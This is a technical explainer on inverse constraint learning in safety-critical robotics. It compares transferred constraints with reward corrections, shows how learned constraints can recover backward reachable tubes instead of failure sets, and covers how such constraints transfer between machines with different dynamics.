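A designer can reuse what an algorithm learned by transferring either the constraint or a correction to the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an expert chooses a safe route worth 1 point over an unsafe one worth 2. Any correction that lowers the unsafe route's value by more than 1 point explains this choice. Suppose the algorithm learns a correction of −1.5, and on a new task the unsafe route is worth 2.5 points and the safe one 0.5. The corrected value of the unsafe route is then 1, so the planner takes it, whereas a transferred constraint would still rule it out.

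The fixed penalty in the detour example fails in the same way, but here the penalty is learned from demonstrations rather than chosen by the designer. The demonstrations show only that the penalty must exceed the reward the expert gave up by obeying the constraint, and a later task may offer a larger reward for violating it.

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that any cost function consistent with the expert will block an unsafe action on a new task if that action would have earned more than the expert's choice on both the old task and the new one. This guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the expert had no reason to approach, such as the yard full of holes. If the shortest route on the new task crosses the yard, the transferred constraint may let the robot drive into a hole.

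The proven upper limit on the number of samples needed is also $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as high for learning a constraint as for learning a correction. This factor is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The real difference may be smaller, since this compares two upper limits.

Experiments on four grids showed both effects. On the original tasks, the corrected reward reached good performance in fewer rounds. For the new tasks, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. The corrected reward then led to unsafe policies, while with the transferred constraint the violation cost fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. Because a higher goal reward can outweigh a penalty, the tests confirm that the failure can happen but do not measure how often it would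 happen in ordinary use.

A soft constraint does not give an absolute guarantee, because a policy can visit states that incur a cost and still stay within its budget. Yue and colleagues still expect a soft constraint to transfer better than a reward correction when the reward changes. The solver can choose a new multiplier for the new task, whereas the size of a correction is fixed. A corrected reward is therefore reasonable for imitating an expert on the original task, but keeping the constraint separate is safer for new tasks.

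### Separating the constraint from an unknown task reward

Separating the constraint from the task reward is harder when the expert's reward is unknown. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) estimates a total reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task reward and a remainder. The designer chooses which features the task reward may use, such as the distance to the goal. The algorithm explains as much of the expert's behaviour as it can with these features and treats the remainder as the constraint.

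Suppose a robot carries an upright bar on a tray. A task reward based on distance to the goal explains why the tray moves to the right, but not why it moves gently enough to keep the bar from tipping. The rest of the learned reward therefore has to discourage tipping. For a new task, the designer replaces the task reward and keeps the rest as a soft constraint, whose limit at each step is the highest cost found in the demonstrations.

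Jang and colleagues gave the method 32 demonstrations with the bar, then tested it in 6,000 simulated settings with three types of object. A run succeeded if the tray and the object reached the goal with the object still upright. The best success rate was 89.1 per cent, and on new objects the method's rate was up to 72 per cent higher than that of ICRL, the next best method. In a separate reaching test, the learned constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward. The other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it, which suggests that they still contained part of the old goal.

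Even at that best rate, about one run in nine failed. The split also depends on which features the designer chooses, because any preference those features don't capture becomes part of the constraint.

### Requirements that only look shared

Pooling tasks helps only if the same rule applies to all of them. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h in town and 100 km/h on a country road, but the recordings contain only the car's speed. An algorithm trained on trips in town might learn a limit of 50, which is too strict for the country road. If the designer then adds a safe country trip at 100, an algorithm that must permit every demonstrated speed will permit 100 everywhere, including outside a school, so the extra task makes the learned constraint more dangerous.

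The designer can solve this by recording the posted limit and learning a constraint on the difference between the car's speed and that limit. "Do not exceed the posted limit" applies on both roads, even though the limit itself differs. Other conditions are harder to list, such as those that determine the safe gap between cars in the example from Liu and colleagues.

A task can also change what counts as a violation. A limit on how far a cup may tilt is useful when a robot carries coffee, but the robot must exceed it to pour the coffee. "Do not spill" applies to both jobs if spilling means liquid lands outside a container. A ban on touching people suits a robot that delivers parcels, but a robot that helps patients stand up needs a limit on force instead.

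Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot may have to clean a tool before using it again, which a constraint on its current position alone cannot express. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order and timing of events and transfers them to new simulated environments. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a rule that appears to be about the surroundings can partly reflect how the demonstrating machine moves.

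A designer can look for these problems by leaving one task out of the training data and testing the learned constraint on it. If the constraint forbids a safe demonstration of that task, it is too strict for that task, either because the training tasks covered too little or because the tasks don't all share the same rule. If it permits a plan that scores much better on the task objective than the expert's, it may be missing a danger that the expert avoided. The expert may also have been inefficient, so someone should inspect the plan before the robot tries it.

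## Does a learned constraint hold for a machine that moves differently?

A constraint learned from one machine may not suit another, because it may reflect the first machine's brakes and steering as well as the obstacles. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so if it gets any closer at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A careful driver never gets into that position, so an observer can't tell from recordings of one whether the rule is "do not touch the wall" or "do not be within 10 metres of the wall at this speed".

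Control engineers have names for the two sets of states involved. The *failure set* $F$ contains the states in which failure has already happened, here contact with the wall. The *backward reachable tube* also includes the states from which the machine can no longer be sure of avoiding failure:

$$
\mathrm{BRT}(F)=\{s:\ \text{whatever the controller does, some disturbance can drive the machine from } s \text{ into } F\}.
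$$

A car moving towards the wall at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/10$ to stop, so the tube contains every state in which the car's distance $d$ from the wall is less than $v^2/10$. The states outside the tube form the *viability kernel*, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes as the largest set in which a controller can remain recursively feasible.

### Why safe behaviour cannot separate the two

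Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that avoiding the failure set and avoiding its tube lead to the same behaviour. Let $P(\pi)$ be any measure of how well policy $\pi$ performs. Their lemma states that these two problems have the same solutions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max_\pi\ P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to } \pi \text{ never entering } F,\\
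&\max_\pi\ P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to } \pi \text{ never entering } \mathrm{BRT}(F).
\end{aligned}
$$

A policy that never enters the failure set cannot enter the tube, because from there it would go on to fail. Conversely, a policy that never enters the tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside the tube. Both problems therefore allow the same policies and have the same best policy.

The first step requires an expert who stays safe even against the worst disturbance. Suppose ice could halve the car's braking, so that it might need 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A car moving at that speed 15 metres from the wall is then in the tube. If the road happens to be dry, a driver can pass through that state and still stop safely, so the recording will include a state from the tube. The recording must also run for long enough. If it ends when the car passes a finish line 5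 metres from the wall, it will leave out any crash that follows.

### What the classifier learns

The lemma shows that the tube explains the demonstrations as well as the failure set does. A theorem in the same paper describes when a learning algorithm will return the tube. The algorithm first trains a policy with no constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. If $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often the policy and the expert visit state $s$, the best possible classifier is

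$$
\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.
$$

If the policy spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 per cent, the score is 0.69. If the expert spends only 0.01 per cent of its time there, the score is 5.3, and if the expert never goes there, the score is infinite. By the theorem, after a single round of training, the states with an infinite score are exactly those in the tube.

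This requires the unconstrained policy to visit every state and the expert to visit every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues meet both requirements by assuming that the policy and the expert maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the classifier can represent any function of the state.

A real expert visits far fewer states, and some safe states can't be reached at all. For example, a car one centimetre from the wall and moving away at 10 metres per second is in no danger, but with limited acceleration it could only have come out of the wall. The classifier will mark this state as unsafe unless a demonstration starts there. Together, demonstrations of many tasks cover more of the safe states, and the paper extends the theorem to that case. With limited data, the classifier is still likely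 to mark some safe states as unsafe because no expert visited them.

### The car experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading, and both cars had a nominal forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change that speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while both limits were 0.7 for the sluggish car. A disturbance could push either car at a speed of up to 0.6 along each axis.

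These numbers matter when a car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it still backs away at 0.3. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so it drifts forward at 0.5 and has to turn away in time, which makes its tube larger.

The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations, with varied starts and goals, from policies that knew where the obstacle was. They then used the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues to learn a constraint for each car. The network's scores ranged from −1 to 1, and they treated a score above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of 8 million states.

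The learned constraints looked similar to the computed tubes, and the sluggish car's learned constraint was larger, as the theorem predicts. According to their caption, the paper's accuracy scores compare the learned sets with the obstacle itself, so the evidence for the tube is mainly the visual match for two cars and one obstacle. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations did not cover well.

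The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle's outline. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier work on constraint learning commonly used agile machines, which can make the algorithms appear to recover the failure set.

### Moving the constraint to another machine

Whether the difference matters depends on which machine gave the demonstrations. We can compare a robot that can stop instantly, the car that needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and a truck that brakes half as hard and needs 20 metres. We assume that each learned constraint is exactly the tube of the machine that gave the demonstrations.

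| Learned from | Used on | Forbidden at 10 m/s | New machine's stopping distance | Safe plans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-stop robot | Truck | Contact with the wall | 20 m | None |
| Truck | Car | Closer than 20 m | 10 m | Those that use the space between 10 and 20 m |
| Car | Truck | Closer than 10 m | 20 m | None |

The robot's constraint is just the wall. By the lemma, a truck that avoids the wall on every plan also avoids its own tube, so it loses nothing by using the robot's constraint. The truck's constraint is too strict for the car, which must start braking at 20 metres although it could safely wait until 10. If the car is already 15 metres from the wall at that speed, no plan satisfies the transferred constraint. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusions about transfer from agile to sluggish machines and from sluggish to agile ones.

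They also say that a constraint from a moderately agile machine is over-cautious for a less agile one, like the car's constraint on the truck. This conflicts with their own lemma. The paper assumes that the tubes are nested, with the moderately agile machine's tube inside the less agile machine's. The transferred set then lies between the failure set and the new machine's own tube:

$$
F\subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{car}}\subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{truck}}.
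$$

Every safe policy for the truck stays out of the truck's tube, which contains the car's smaller one, so the transferred constraint rules out no safe policy. The paper argues that the states the truck must avoid under the transferred constraint form a superset of the truck's own tube. That is true only because the two sets are equal. To stay at least $v^2/10$ from the wall all the way to a stop, the truck has to start braking at $v^2/5$ from the wall, which is where its own tube begins.

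A constraint learned from one machine can be too cautious for another when their tubes are not nested. Suppose one vehicle brakes well but steers badly, and another steers well but brakes badly. Close to a narrow pillar, the second vehicle can swerve where the first would crash, so the first vehicle's constraint forbids some states that are safe for the second.

For the truck, the greater danger is using the car's constraint as if it accounted for the truck's braking. The lemma covers a planner that checks the whole trajectory, but a controller that only checks whether the current state is permitted would let the truck reach 10 metres from the wall at full speed. Even if the truck then braked fully, it would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

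### Why a controller may want the tube

On the machine that gave the demonstrations, the tube can be more useful than the failure set. A *safety filter* checks the command from an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible when it would lead to danger. Many filters use a *control barrier function* $B$, which is zero or positive in the states the machine may occupy. At each moment the filter requires

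$$
\dot B+\alpha B\ge 0,
$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary.

For the car, $B=d-v^2/10$ is the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $\alpha=1$ per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the filter requires no braking at 20 metres from the wall, at least 2.5 metres per second squared at 15 metres, and the full 5 at 10 metres. A filter built from the failure set would use $B=d$. Its condition, $d\ge v$, does not involve the brakes. At 10 metres per second, the condition first fails when the car is just less than 10 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

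Engineers can compute the tube directly if they know the failure set and the dynamics, but grid methods become impractical as the number of state variables grows. They can also estimate the tube from demonstrations, without specifying the failure set. Qadri and colleagues add that knowing the tube should reduce the number of samples needed to train a safe policy.

Yang and Sibai applied the idea in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). They learned a constraint from safe demonstrations, used it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trained a barrier function on the labels. The table compares the resulting filters with filters trained on the true labels and with an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage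 that succeeded.

| Simulated machine | Learned labels | True labels | Edge of the demonstrated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

The car is the most relevant case because it can't stop and has to start turning well before the obstacle. Its filter did nearly as well with learned labels as with true ones. The quadrotor's filter did much worse, partly because of a shortcut that sped up training. Without the shortcut, the collision rate was 9.3 per cent. The method also requires the dynamics and an ordinary controller that completes the task. Its results depend heavily on the score at which a state counts as unsafe.

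For the robot that can stop instantly, the tube and the obstacle are the same. The learned constraint still marked distant parts of the map as unsafe, because the demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle.

### Removing the machine from the constraint

Qadri and colleagues propose, as one remedy, learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the network's only input is the car's position, it cannot learn a rule about speed. The driver sometimes drives slowly up to the wall, so the demonstrations include positions near it, and the network can learn that they are safe.

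In 2020, Malik and colleagues used this approach to transfer a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot to a simpler point robot. They retrained the network on the first robot's position alone, because the two robots shared little else. They also transferred the original constraint to a copy of the four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The point robot and the disabled robot both performed at the expert's level. With constraints from two other methods, these robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, which suggests that those constraints forbade too much. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated both transfers and obtained slightly better results with its own method.

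These tests were encouraging but not very demanding. A robot with two disabled legs can only do things the intact robot can also do, so transferring the constraint to this less agile machine should not rule out any safe plans. The true constraint was also just a straight line that the robots must not cross.

Choosing suitable features can be difficult. If a car cannot reverse and its turning circle is too wide for a dead-end alley, no expert will drive into the alley at any speed. A constraint on position alone will then forbid a small robot from entering, even though it could turn around there. Qadri and colleagues therefore add the condition that the new machine must be able to match the expert's behaviour. Removing speed from the features also makes it impossible to learn a real speed limit. For rewards rather than constraints, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains a network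 to represent the dynamics and the goal separately, and reports successful transfer to new combinations of the two in simulation.

The other remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several machines and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. Each tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it may be much smaller than any single tube. The gain depends on how the machines differ. Adding the truck's demonstrations to the car's would change nothing, because the car's tube is already inside the truck's. Combining the vehicle that brakes well with the one that steers well would remove from the forbidden set any state that either could escape.

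The paper does not test this remedy, and learning errors could make it dangerous. If one constraint wrongly permits a state, every machine is allowed to enter it. If each of three constraints misses a different 2 per cent of the failure set, their intersection misses 6 per cent.

Experiments on learning rewards give some indirect support for using several machines. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that learned under one fixed set of dynamics did as well as the others when all the dynamics revealed the same information about the reward, but fell behind as the dynamics became more varied.

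### When the dynamics and the constraint's form are known

The theorem covers a classifier that can forbid any set of states and learns only from how often states are visited. It does not apply to methods that assume known dynamics and an explicit constraint family, such as those of Chou and colleagues. The lemma still applies to these methods, so they can separate the wall from the tube only if the constraint family does.

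Suppose the driver wants to park as quickly and as far forward as possible, brakes fully from 10 metres, and stops at the wall. If the family contains only position limits, the limit must be at the wall. The known braking limit explains why the driver began braking 10 metres earlier, so the program doesn't need a constraint for that.

Suppose the family also includes speed-dependent rules of the form $d\ge kv^2$. The wall corresponds to $k=0$ and the tube to $k=0.1$, and every value in between fits the recording equally well. A query about a state 5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second would return "undetermined", because $k=0$ permits the state and $k=0.1$ forbids it. The guaranteed unsafe set therefore leaves out the part of the tube in front of the wall, although a method that returns a single best estimate might include it.

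Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, infer the position of the obstacle itself from the behaviour of robots with inertia. One robot observes another whose safety filter has just changed its command. The observer knows the dynamics, the original command, the filter's settings, and the obstacle's shape and size, but not its position. The direction of the change shows which way the obstacle lies, and the filter's equation gives the distance.

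For example, suppose the obstacle is a circle of radius 1 and the filter lets $B$, the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius, fall by at most half per step. The filter slows a robot that was heading straight for the obstacle, and the robot moves from position 0 to position 2. If the centre is at $p$, then

$$
(p-2)^2-1=\tfrac12\,(p^2-1),
$$

which gives $p=7$ or $p=1$. The filter pushed the robot backwards, so the obstacle must be ahead of it, at 7. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the answer is unique for obstacles of this kind if the filter is active and the robot can move in every relevant direction. Another robot can then use the obstacle's position with its own dynamics. The method is less suitable for human experts, whose original intentions and safety rules are unknown.

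An explicit family of constraints is not enough unless the method also uses the dynamics well. Zhang and colleagues estimated the position limits of HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot with a program that used learned dynamics, and its estimates erred only on the safe side. They gave the same one-parameter family to ICSDICE, which compares how often different policies visit each state. The true limit was −3 for both robots. ICSDICE put it at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which forbids much of the safe space, and at −3.99 for the four-legged robot, which permits almost one unit of unsafe space. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ICSDICE also used recordings of suboptimal behaviour.

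The dynamics model must also match the machine in the recordings. If an engineer assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared when it can only manage 5, the calculated stopping distance will be only 6.25 metres, and the driver will seem to have braked too early. With the speed-dependent family, the program will account for this by inferring the rule $d\ge 0.1v^2$. The car's weak brakes will become part of the learned constraint, and a vehicle with better brakes will have to obey it.
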